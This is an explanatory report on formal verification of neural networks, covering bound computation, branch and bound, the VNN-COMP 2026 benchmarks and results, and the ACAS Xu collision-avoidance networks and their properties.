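# Why neural network verification benchmarks lack real applications: specifications, hard instances and network architectures

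## How a network is verified and what a benchmark contains

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove that a trained network meets a stated condition for every input in a given set. Ordinary testing checks the network on only a finite number of examples. A verifier is a program that either proves the condition over the whole set or returns an input that breaks it. Researchers evaluate verifiers on benchmarks, which are collections of verification problems. Since 2020, many researchers have entered their verifiers in a yearly contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP).

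Critics complain that the properties in these benchmarks do not come from systems in use, that nobody understands well what makes a problem hard, and that the networks cover too few architectures. Judging these complaints takes some knowledge of how a verifier works and where it gets stuck.

### The problem

A neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases) and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. In benchmark networks that function is most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls the unit active in the positive case and inactive in the negative one.

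A specification, or property, joins a condition P on the inputs to a condition Q on the outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state the verification problem as deciding whether

for all x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

A counterexample is an input x that satisfies P while f(x) fails Q. The property holds exactly when no counterexample exists.

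Writing down P and Q can be the hard part. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of a classifier that sorts pictures of animals. It is correct if it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but anyone who could define mathematically which pictures show a dog would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore use conditions they can formalise, most often local robustness, which requires the network's answer to stay the same when each pixel of a given image changes by at most a small amount epsilon. Such a property needs only an image, a label and a number, so a researcher can generate thousands without speaking to anyone who operates a system. Other properties need someone who knows the application. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, where the network must not advise "clear of conflict"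 if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" for a violated property, and complete if it would settle every problem given enough time. Many useful methods are sound but not complete. They compute a guaranteed bound on the network's output and return "unknown" when the bound is too loose to show whether the property holds.

### Computing limits on the output

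A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the main methods at work:

y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1.

The property to prove is that y is at most 0.6. With r = ReLU(x) and s = ReLU(x − 0.5), the output is y = r − 2s. A sketch shows that y is 0 for negative x, climbs to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so the property holds with a margin of 0.1. Nobody can sketch a network with thousands of ReLUs and hundreds of inputs, so a verifier computes an upper bound on y and compares it with 0.6.

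**Interval bounds** are the cheapest way to get one. The verifier stores a lowest and a highest value for every unit and works forward layer by layer. For a weighted sum z = Wx + b, the lower limit is

lower(z) = W⁺ lower(x) + W⁻ upper(x) + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. Swapping "lower" and "upper" gives the upper limit, and a ReLU simply acts on both ends of its interval. In the example r lies in [0, 1]. The input of s lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so s lies in [0, 0.5]. The highest conceivable y is then 1 − 2 × 0 = 1, which does not prove the property.

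The limit of 1 is correct but looser than necessary. It combines r = 1, which requires x = 1, with s = 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5. Interval arithmetic ignores that both units depend on the same x, and the resulting bounds get looser as layers are added. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives a small worked example in which interval bounds put the output between −56 and 32, while its true range is −33.0 to 18.89.

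**The triangle relaxation** keeps some of the lost link. A relaxation is a simpler set of constraints that contains every true behaviour of a unit and possibly more. Only some ReLUs need one. If the input of a ReLU cannot be negative within the allowed set, the unit just copies its input; if it cannot be positive, the unit outputs zero. Both are linear. The trouble comes from unstable ReLUs, whose input can take either sign. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u and output a, Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, uses three constraints:

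a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The bent graph of the ReLU forms two of its sides, and no smaller convex region contains that graph. Because the constraints are all linear, linear programming can find the largest output they permit.

Both ReLUs in the example are unstable. For r, l = −1 and u = 1, so r can be at most (x + 1)/2. For s, the constraints that matter are s ≥ 0 and s ≥ x − 0.5. To maximize y = r − 2s, the solver sets r as high and s as low as the constraints allow. Up to x = 0.5, s can stay at zero and y rises to (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Beyond that, s must grow and y falls. The limit is therefore 0.75, which is better than 1 but still too high. All of the excess comes from r, which the triangle allows to reach 0.75 at x = 0.5, where its true value is 0.5.

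**Linear bound propagation** reaches similar limits at lower cost. Linear programs become slow on larger networks: Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, needed more than two seconds for each one on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, and a proof may need thousands. Bound propagation instead keeps a single line above each unstable ReLU and a single line below it, then substitutes backwards from the output until only the input remains. The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line is a ≥ αz, where, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) sets out, α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example this gives

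y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α.

The limit now depends on the slope α. With α = 0, the limit over the whole range of x is 1, no better than intervals. With α = 1, it is 3, which is worse. With α = 0.25, the term in x vanishes and the limit is 0.75, the same as the linear program's. The α-CROWN method searches for good slopes by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment also used to train networks. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the resulting limits as competitive with linear programming, and the arithmetic suits graphics processors. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, is based on this technique.

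### Branch and bound

A limit of 0.75 leaves the example undecided, so the verifier splits the problem into cases. It can consider one case where r is inactive and another where r is active.

- If r is inactive, x lies between −1 and 0 and r = 0. The input of s now lies between −1.5 and −0.5, so s is 0 as well, and y = 0.
- If r is active, x lies between 0 and 1 and r = x exactly. The unit s is still unstable, but its triangle gives s ≥ 0 and s ≥ x − 0.5, so y is at most x − 2 max(0, x − 0.5). That expression peaks at 0.5.

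The larger of the two limits is 0.5, which is below 0.6, so the verifier has proved the property without splitting on s.

Branch and bound repeats this step as needed. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, takes one, splits it and computes a limit for each part. It discards a part if the limit proves the property there, and otherwise adds the part to the list. It also tries concrete inputs, and if one breaks the property, it stops and returns that input. For ReLU networks the method is complete in principle, because in the worst case the verifier fixes every ReLU as active or inactive, which leaves an ordinary linear program. Bunel and colleagues showed in 2020 that several earlier verifiers, including Reluplex and Ehlers's tool Planet, are special cases of branch and bound.

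A verifier can also split the range of the inputs. If it used only interval bounds on the example and kept halving any piece it could not prove, it would finish with six pieces, compared with two for the triangle with a split on r. The difference hardly matters with one input, but a small image with 784 pixels has far too many inputs to split this way. Bunel and colleagues found that their best input-splitting method did excellently on aircraft networks with five inputs but poorly on image networks. Tighter bounds leave fewer cases to check but require more work on each, and designers of verifiers put much of their effort into balancing the two.

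In this example, the person who writes the property also affects how hard it is to verify, and whether it is true, by choosing the threshold. For the same network, interval bounds would immediately prove the property with a threshold of 1, and the triangle relaxation would be enough for 0.8. For 0.4 the property is false, and x = 0.5 is a counterexample. Epsilon has a similar effect in a robustness property, and an author who picks it carelessly can fill a benchmark with problems that a verifier settles within a second or never settles.

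### Instances, files and scores

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the competition report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), defines an instance as one network, one specification and one time limit, and a benchmark as a set of related instances. A typical benchmark might contain one handwritten-digit classifier and a hundred images, each with its own epsilon.

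Two standard files describe the mathematical part of an instance. An ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) file stores the network's operations and weights. A separate VNN-LIB file contains the property. The older version of this format calls the inputs X0, X1 and so on, and the outputs Y0, Y1 and so on. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the files are kept separate so that people can verify the same network file they deploy, without re-encoding the network as formulas.

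A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample that the verifier should look for, so its author has to negate the desired output condition. For the toy network, the file would require X0 ≥ −1, X0 ≤ 1 and Y0 > 0.6. If no input meets all three conditions, the verifier prints "unsat" (unsatisfiable) and the property holds. If some input does, it prints "sat" and the property is violated. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a robustness property can be written in one line of mathematics but takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB for an image network, because every pixel needs its own limits. The older format also restricts which properties an author can express, which matters for applications such as databases and power grids.

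In the competition, the time limits for a benchmark's instances can total at most six hours, which allows six instances of an hour each or a hundred of 3.6 minutes. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100. A benchmark that every tool solves completely therefore doesn't distinguish between them, because they all receive 100. When a benchmark is so hard that the best tool solves only one instance, that instance is worth 100 points.

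Scoring requires knowing the correct answer to each instance, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is generally unknown in advance. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must support it with a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it in a reference program. No comparable check exists for "holds", so a tool that wrongly reports "holds" loses points only if a competitor finds a valid counterexample; otherwise, the wrong answer counts as correct.

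Rounding makes counterexamples harder to check, because many verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, while computers run them in finite precision. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the conditions by a small amount, so two contradictory answers to one instance could both count as right. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its conditions exactly. If the output misses its conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer no longer counts against another tool that reported "holds".

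### Worst cases and experiments

Theory is of little use in ranking verifiers. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems can be checked quickly, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. Strictly, the NP-complete task is finding a counterexample. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete.

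Sälzer and Lange (2021) closed gaps in the original proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. To show that counterexamples are quick to check, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing the input, but they didn't show that the number of digits in it stays manageable. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive, which leaves a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. Their proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number is bounded, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs of an early ACAS Xu network.

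Verification remains hard even for small or narrow networks. Sälzer and Lange showed that it is NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving a property holds is correspondingly hard for such networks, over any input region that contains an open set. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) extends NP-completeness to networks only four units wide.

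These results concern worst-case instances. In trained networks, many ReLUs are stable or irrelevant to the property, and a verifier can finish in seconds. How often that happens has to be measured by experiment, and the result depends on the networks and properties tested. *Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) made the first experimental comparison of published tools, running four methods on three data sets with two hours for each property. ACAS came from the prototype aircraft system. CollisionDetection came from Ehlers and uses a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. TwinStream was synthetic. Its networks had random weights and two identical halves that cancel out, so the correct answer was known by construction.

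| Share of properties solved | ACAS (188) | CollisionDetection (500) | TwinStream (81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 79.79% | 99.4% | 53.09% |
| Planet | 46.28% | 100% | 62.96% |
| Mixed integer programming | 49.47% | 100% | 65.43% |
| Branch and bound | 83.51% | 100% | 28.40% |

Mixed integer programming here means writing the state of each ReLU as a variable that is 0 or 1 and passing the problem to a general-purpose optimiser. Branch and bound, in the simple input-splitting form of 2017, came first on ACAS and last on TwinStream. On CollisionDetection it solved everything but was the slowest of the four, averaging 29 seconds on properties that hold, compared with 0.18 seconds for Planet. A researcher who saw only the ACAS results would have pursued a different line of work from one who saw only the TwinStream results, so what counts as progress in this field depends on what the benchmarks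 contain.

The comparison also showed that an implementation of a theoretically sound method can be unsound. Reluplex had reported that three CollisionDetection properties held, but the other tools found counterexamples, and Reluplex's developers traced the error to numerical instability.

### The complaints in the early collections

Before 2017 researchers had no shared benchmarks, and most tested their own method without comparing it with others. By 2020 Bunel and colleagues had enlarged the benchmark collection from three data sets to six. Both of their papers contain the observations behind the three complaints, though neither states the complaints explicitly.

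ACAS differed from the other benchmarks from the start in where its properties came from. Cordeiro and colleagues credit its requirements to the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software, although the networks were an early prototype. The CollisionDetection properties came from a search for the size of the region around each training example where the prediction stays constant. The digit classifiers added by 2020 came with robustness properties at preset values of epsilon. Bunel and colleagues warned in 2017 that TwinStream's random weights might not represent real use.

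They also thought the collections revealed too little about difficulty. They thought CollisionDetection was not very challenging, because all four methods finished it well within the time limit. In 2020 they objected that existing data sets could not be used to study the effect of depth, width or number of inputs, so they built PCAMNIST, which changes one such factor at a time. It has 27 networks, and they cautioned against generalising from so few.

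The range of network architectures that verifiers could handle grew slowly. Reluplex handled only ReLUs, and Ehlers wrote Planet partly to add max pooling, an operation common in image networks that outputs the largest of several values. By 2020 Bunel and colleagues considered convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, essential to a fair evaluation, and added two small ones. Every network in the six data sets was still piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions on each of which the network is a linear function. They justified this restriction by saying that most networks in practical use were piecewise linear. This reasoning does not apply to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because the softmax function in their attention layers uses exponentials. The developers of α,β-CROWN now list transformers and residual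 connections among the structures it supports, so a benchmark author in 2026 can no longer justify leaving out transformers by saying that no verifier accepts them.

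## The 2026 competition: where its networks and properties come from

VNN-COMP 2026 had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances in total. The regular track had 24 benchmarks (3,373 instances) and the extended track had six (245 instances). Counting who supplied the benchmarks is a first test of the complaint that real applications are missing.

### How a benchmark gets in

On its website, VNN-COMP invites proposals for benchmarks that test verifiers on "important real-world problems". A proposer supplies the networks, the properties and a script that generates instances from a random seed. The seed helps prevent teams from tuning their tools to the final instances. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that teams fix their tools' settings before the organisers publish those instances.

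This requirement suits some properties better than others. A script can pick a hundred images at random and allow perturbations of up to epsilon around each, but it can't produce a new safety requirement for an aircraft. The ACAS Xu benchmark still uses its original ten properties. Collins Aerospace uses a script to generate two kinds of property around random test points, and wrote a third kind by hand.

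Proposers also choose how to divide the six hours allowed per benchmark. ACAS Xu gets 116 seconds for each of its 186 instances, although some of the original runs took days. The text benchmark safeNLP gets 20 seconds for each of its 1,080 instances. The organisers did not enforce the cap strictly, since LinearizeNN has 15 hours and the power-grid benchmark ML4ACOPF has 11.5.

The competing teams then vote on the proposals. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote. In 2026 every proposal got at least one vote, so voting decided only which ranking a benchmark counted towards. Teams have a reason to favour problems their own tool can read. Four of the six extended benchmarks exist only in the new VNN-LIB 2.0 format, and only six of the 13 tools scored on that track.

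Some application requirements fall outside the competition. Whether two aircraft ever collide, for example, is a closed-loop question, because it depends on how the network and the aircraft behave together over time. Sasaki and colleagues, reporting on the 2026 round of the sister competition ARCH-COMP, describe VNN-COMP as covering open-loop specifications and their own category as covering closed-loop behaviour. Counting only VNN-COMP benchmarks therefore understates how many control problems researchers in the wider field work on.

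### A census of the regular track

Ladner and colleagues reproduce the proposers' descriptions of 23 of the 24 regular benchmarks. They had not yet obtained one for MalBeWare, a malware classifier, or for any of the six extended benchmarks. In the table, "research" means that academics trained the network for a study. The proposers wrote the property unless the last column names someone else. "Stony Brook" refers to the university team behind two tools in the competition, nnenum and Vibecheck.

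| Benchmark | Instances | Proposed by | Network | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | no one named | prototype for an aircraft system | turn advisories, by the system's engineers |
| Collins RUL CNN | 62 | Collins Aerospace | company model for future avionics | estimates of a part's remaining life |
| NN4Sys | 194 | α,β-CROWN team, Northeastern University | research, databases and video streaming | error limits, monotonicity |
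| LSNC-ReLU | 80 | α,β-CROWN team | research, drone control | stability |
| ML4ACOPF | 69 | Georgia Tech, Los Alamos | research, power grids | grid constraints |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | Stony Brook | research, aircraft taxiing | error of a linear approximation |
| cGAN | 21 | Stony Brook | research, generated road images | image matches requested distance |
| cersyve | 12 | Tsinghua, Carnegie Mellon | research, control tasks | validity of a safety certificate |
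| safeNLP | 1,080 | Casadio and three colleagues | research, chatbot questions | robustness |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | α,β-CROWN team | research, photographs | robustness |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | α,β-CROWN team | research, photographs | robustness |
| ViT | 200 | α,β-CROWN team | research, photographs | robustness |
| CORA | 180 | CORA team | research, digits and photographs | robustness |
| MetaRoom | 100 | Carnegie Mellon, Illinois | research, indoor objects | robustness to camera movement |
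| Dist Shift | 72 | Marabou team | research, digits | robustness to slanting |
| YOLO | 72 | α,β-CROWN team | research, object detection | robustness |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | author of SuperSimple | research, photographs | robustness |
| Traffic Signs | 45 | West University of Timisoara | research, road signs | robustness |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | Stony Brook | standard image classifier | robustness |
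| ReluSplitter | 120 | NeuralSAT team | altered copies of older networks | inherited from older benchmarks |
| SAT ReLU | 100 | University of Manchester | built from logic formulas | known answer |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | α,β-CROWN team | made to test verifiers | hidden counterexamples |
| TLL Verify Bench | 32 | University of California, Irvine | randomly generated | random threshold |
| MalBeWare | 150 | no description | malware classifier | no description |
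| **Regular track** | **3,373** | | | |
| Six extended benchmarks | 245 | no description | | |
| **Both tracks** | **3,618** | | | |

No benchmark proposer describes a deployed network. ACAS Xu and Collins RUL CNN come closest, because engineers designed those networks for a particular aircraft function. Together they supply 248 instances, or 7% of the regular track. The seven undocumented benchmarks contain another 395 instances, which cannot be judged.

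For another six benchmarks, academic researchers wrote task-specific conditions, some of which would be meaningful to an operator. ML4ACOPF checks whether a network that predicts settings for a power grid respects engineering limits on voltage and line flow. Its proposers come from power-system optimisation and did not enter a verifier. But they chose how far electricity demand may vary and how large a breach to tolerate by testing whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample, so these numbers come at least partly from a wish for interesting instances.

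Eleven benchmarks test some form of robustness. The properties they check are generic, although several of the networks are meant for a specific application. safeNLP concerns people asking a chatbot whether it is human or asking it for medical advice, and the traffic-sign networks are meant for self-driving cars.

Robustness testing makes up 66% of the competition's instances but 46% of the score, because every benchmark counts equally towards the score, whatever its number of instances. One benchmark, safeNLP, supplies 32% of the instances in the regular track, and without it robustness testing would make up half of the instances. The eight benchmarks with application-specific properties make up a fifth of the instances and a third of the score.

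Teams that entered a verifier in 2026 proposed 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team alone proposed seven. Despite the apparent conflict of interest, the scores don't show an advantage. α,β-CROWN got the full 100 points on all 17 benchmarks that its developers did not propose, and averaged 92 on their own seven. The influence of tool teams is clearer in what they chose to propose. Five of the α,β-CROWN team's seven benchmarks are standard image tasks or tests of verifiers, and the team selected many of the image instances by discarding those that a basic version of its own method could already prove.

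### What the tools solved

α,β-CROWN won with 3,164 correct answers in the regular track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, and the French tool PyRAT was third with 2,679.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, one of the organisers, wrote one of the entrants, SuperSimple, to find out how much elementary methods can solve. It first searches for a counterexample by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges an input to bring the output closer to a violation while keeping the input within the allowed set. If that fails, it computes linear bounds, once with fixed slopes and once with optimised ones, but it never splits a problem into cases. Kaulen reasoned that if such a tool solves nearly all of a benchmark, the benchmark is of little use for measuring further progress.

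SuperSimple gave 1,551 correct answers, 46% of the track. That figure overstates how easy the problems are, because 823 of those answers came from safeNLP. On the other 23 benchmarks, SuperSimple solved 728 of 2,293 instances, or 32%. It was also far better at finding violations than at proving that properties hold. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. The figure also understates how easy some problems are, because SuperSimple solved no instances on eight benchmarks, including Collins RUL CNN. Seven tools solved every Collins RUL CNN instance, so SuperSimple probably failed to run there.

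By Kaulen's criterion, only the MalBeWare and CORA benchmarks look exhausted. SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances in MalBeWare and 147 in CORA, where the best tools solved 152. Many more benchmarks are no longer informative about the top-ranked tools. α,β-CROWN solved every instance of 13 regular benchmarks, and Vibecheck, the other leading tool, did the same on ten of them, so those ten don't distinguish the two.

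Sorting the results by the origin of the property shows where difficulty remains.

| Origin of the property | Benchmarks | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers of the system | 2 | 248 | 248 | 248 | 92 |
| Researchers, specific to the task | 6 | 436 | 434 | 422 | 64 |
| Researchers, robustness | 11 | 2,227 | 2,021 | 1,985 | 1,118 |
| Made to test verifiers | 4 | 312 | 311 | 305 | 128 |
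| No description | 1 | 150 | 150 | 148 | 149 |
| Total | 24 | 3,373 | 3,164 | 3,108 | 1,551 |

Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN failed to answer correctly, 206 are robustness problems on images. It missed only two of the 684 instances with application-specific properties. These instances are not trivial, since SuperSimple solved fewer than a quarter of them, but the best tools can now handle them. The underlying applications may still be hard to verify. For example, the NN4Sys proposers replaced a database component made of several linked networks with a single larger network, because tools could not handle the switching between them. α,β-CROWN solved every instance of this simplified problem.

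The final scores are sensitive to a few instances in small benchmarks. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0 points out of 2,400 and Vibecheck scored 2,278.6. More than half of that gap comes from Traffic Signs, where α,β-CROWN found 14 more counterexamples and gained 38.9 points. On safeNLP, 14 more answers would have added 1.3 points. Penalties are also larger in small benchmarks. α,β-CROWN missed first place on SoundnessBench because of one wrong answer, and on cersyve, which has 12 instances, the penalty for one wrong answer is larger than the total for solving the other 11. α,β-CROWN lost the most points on ViT, where the tool ACT reported "holds" for all 200 instances and no other tool solved more than 123.

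On the extended track, α,β-CROWN received full marks on all six benchmarks. In one of them, a cruise-control problem with 50 instances, it got credit for 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each got credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, contradictory answers must both have earned points on at least one instance, presumably because of the tolerance for rounding errors.

### A verifier written in two months

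According to the University of Illinois' *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, Huan Zhang's team began developing α,β-CROWN in 2020. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook built Vibecheck in two months. They "vibe-coded" it, meaning that an AI system wrote the program at their direction. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck reached 97% of the winner's score and had no wrong answers in the regular track. (Since a wrong "holds" can go unnoticed, this is weaker evidence of correctness than it sounds.)

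Most of what Vibecheck does was already in the literature. It combines bound propagation, optimised slopes, mixed integer programming and two established ways of representing sets of outputs. Its developers describe only the branch-and-bound solver, which runs on a graphics processor, as "maybe new". Bak had also spent years on nnenum, so the agent worked under someone who knew where verifiers go wrong, and the competition had published thousands of instances for testing each version. The two months were thus spent assembling known methods under expert direction, which takes much less time than inventing them. Still, nnenum finished eleventh, although the comparison is not quite fair because nnenum uses no graphics processor and its team entered it on only about half of the benchmarks.

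Another newcomer, Agate, was an early version of a one-person project, entered by David Shriver. A last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid, and it gave 955 wrong answers and scored zero.

If competent verifiers now take only months to write, good problems may be scarcer than good verifiers. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a similar change in ordinary software, where AI is making proofs easier to produce and the main difficulty is becoming deciding what to prove and how to model it. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, but the VNN-COMP results fit their account, at least for application properties. The results fit it less well for image networks, where better methods are still needed. No tool proved a single traffic-sign property, and α,β-CROWN left 77 vision-transformer instances unsolved.

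### From 2025 to 2026, and the organisers' plans

The number of tools in the competition grew faster than the number of benchmarks. Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew, leaving seven tools in the ranking. All seven returned in 2026, along with six new ones, while the number of benchmarks rose only from 25 to 30.

The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, mostly by taking in benchmarks from the extended track. An overview table in the 2026 competition report still labels 16 benchmarks as regular and nine as extended. Those are the 2025 totals, so the organisers seem to have reused that year's table. If so, seven of the eight additions were in the extended track in 2025, including ML4ACOPF, ViT and Traffic Signs. The eighth, Challenging Certified Training, is new and consists of robustness problems on two familiar image collections. The other four new benchmarks joined the extended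 track, and two of them are named after ACAS Xu.

The ranking below first place changed more than the problems did. NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth, although both competition reports list the same version of it. Vibecheck and PyRAT overtook it, and 86 wrong answers on safeNLP reduced its score on that benchmark to zero.

For future editions, Ladner and colleagues want to use known answers as ground truth where they exist, keep some benchmarks fixed to track progress from year to year, and reduce the tuning of tools to particular problems. In the longer term, they would like tools to provide a checkable proof whenever they report that a property holds. These plans would make the measurements more trustworthy, but none of them sets conditions on where a network or a property comes from. The organisers rely on persuasion instead. They hope that the wide adoption of VNN-LIB 2.0 will encourage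 people to propose difficult benchmarks, and they scheduled half an hour of a workshop at the AAAI conference in Singapore in January 2026 to teach newcomers how to build one.

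## ACAS Xu: aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu tracks the traffic around an unmanned aircraft and advises a manoeuvre when another aircraft comes too close. Researchers copied its turning logic into 45 small neural networks, which became a test case for verifiers in 2017 and are still in the regular track of VNN-COMP. No other benchmark there has a stronger claim to come from a safety-critical system, but the system, the networks and the properties that verifiers check have different histories.

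### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The turning logic began as a table of scores, one for every possible advisory in every situation. Its designers computed the scores by modelling an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities. The table took up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). Removing entries to shrink it by a factor of 180 still left 600 million numbers, or more than 2 gigabytes. An ordinary computer holds that easily, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted a version that would run on existing equipment. They thought 120 megabytes would be small enough.

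Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of situations. A neural network needed only 2.4 megabytes but was hard to train, because the best and second-best scores in the table are often so close that a small error can swap them. With the usual squared-error penalty, the network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues then more heavily penalised errors that pushed the scores towards the wrong order, which raised agreement to 90–94%. In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and operation, partly because it smooths out the jumps between table entries.

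One large network took too long to evaluate, so the developers replaced it with 45 smaller ones. There is one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the own aircraft's heading
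- ψ, the intruder's heading, relative to the own aircraft's heading
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds, in feet per second

Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in total. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and right turns (3 degrees per second). The advisory is the option with the lowest score.

### The ten properties

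Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks to test Reluplex. They wanted to show that the networks give no unnecessary turn advisories, that regions that should produce a single advisory produce no others, and that strong turns do not appear when τ is large.

| | Situation | Requirement | Networks tested | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 hold, 4 undecided |
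| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the worst score | 36 | 1 holds, 35 violated |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All hold |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All hold |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Holds |
| 6 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds |
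| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Undecided |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, after a weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Violated |
| 9 | Intruder near, after a weak right | Strong left | 1 | Holds |
| 10 | Intruder far away, after a strong left | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds |

Property 3 shows what such a requirement looks like in full. Its input condition is

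1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960,

where the angles are in radians. The ends of the networks' input range supply the missing upper limits, which are π for ψ and 1,200 for both speeds. Writing y for the scores, the output condition is

y(clear of conflict) > min{y(weak left), y(weak right), y(strong left), y(strong right)}.

The property covers cases where the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the own aircraft. It requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict". Advising any turn satisfies the property, even a turn in the wrong direction.

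In the situations property 3 covers, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn moves the own aircraft about 22 feet to the side. If the aircraft are at the same height, an advisory that satisfies the property comes far too late to keep them 500 feet apart, the usual threshold for a near mid-air collision. The property is a sensible check, since a network that failed it would be badly wrong, but passing it does not by itself prevent a collision.

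The input region also makes up only about one part in 40 million of a network's input range by volume. Other properties cover more, and property 7 applies to the whole input range of its network. But for the network that handles encounters at equal height with no earlier turn advisory, the properties Katz and colleagues tested cover less than 0.1% of the input range in total.

The violated properties also show that the list was provisional. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues later judged this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8, by contrast, was a real defect. It revealed an input where the network disagreed with the table, which confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations and gave the developers a reason to retrain the network.

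### What entered the standard

RTCA, the American body that writes standards for aviation electronics, published the 1,935-page standard for ACAS Xu, *DO-386*, in December 2020. The algorithm volume of the European edition, EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), separates the software into a module that tracks other aircraft and one that gives climb, descend and turn advisories. Its scope statement refers readers elsewhere for how the lookup tables are optimised and does not mention neural networks, which shows that the standard adopted the tables.

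NASA's Ikhana aircraft carried ACAS Xu in a successful flight test in 2014, but the first paper on compressing the table with a neural network appeared in 2016, so that test is no evidence that the networks flew. Katz and colleagues described the 45 networks in 2017 as an early prototype intended for use on board aircraft. Neither they nor Julian and colleagues report a flight using the networks. The networks' documented uses have been in research and teaching. For example, MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* uses them to demonstrate the company's verification software.

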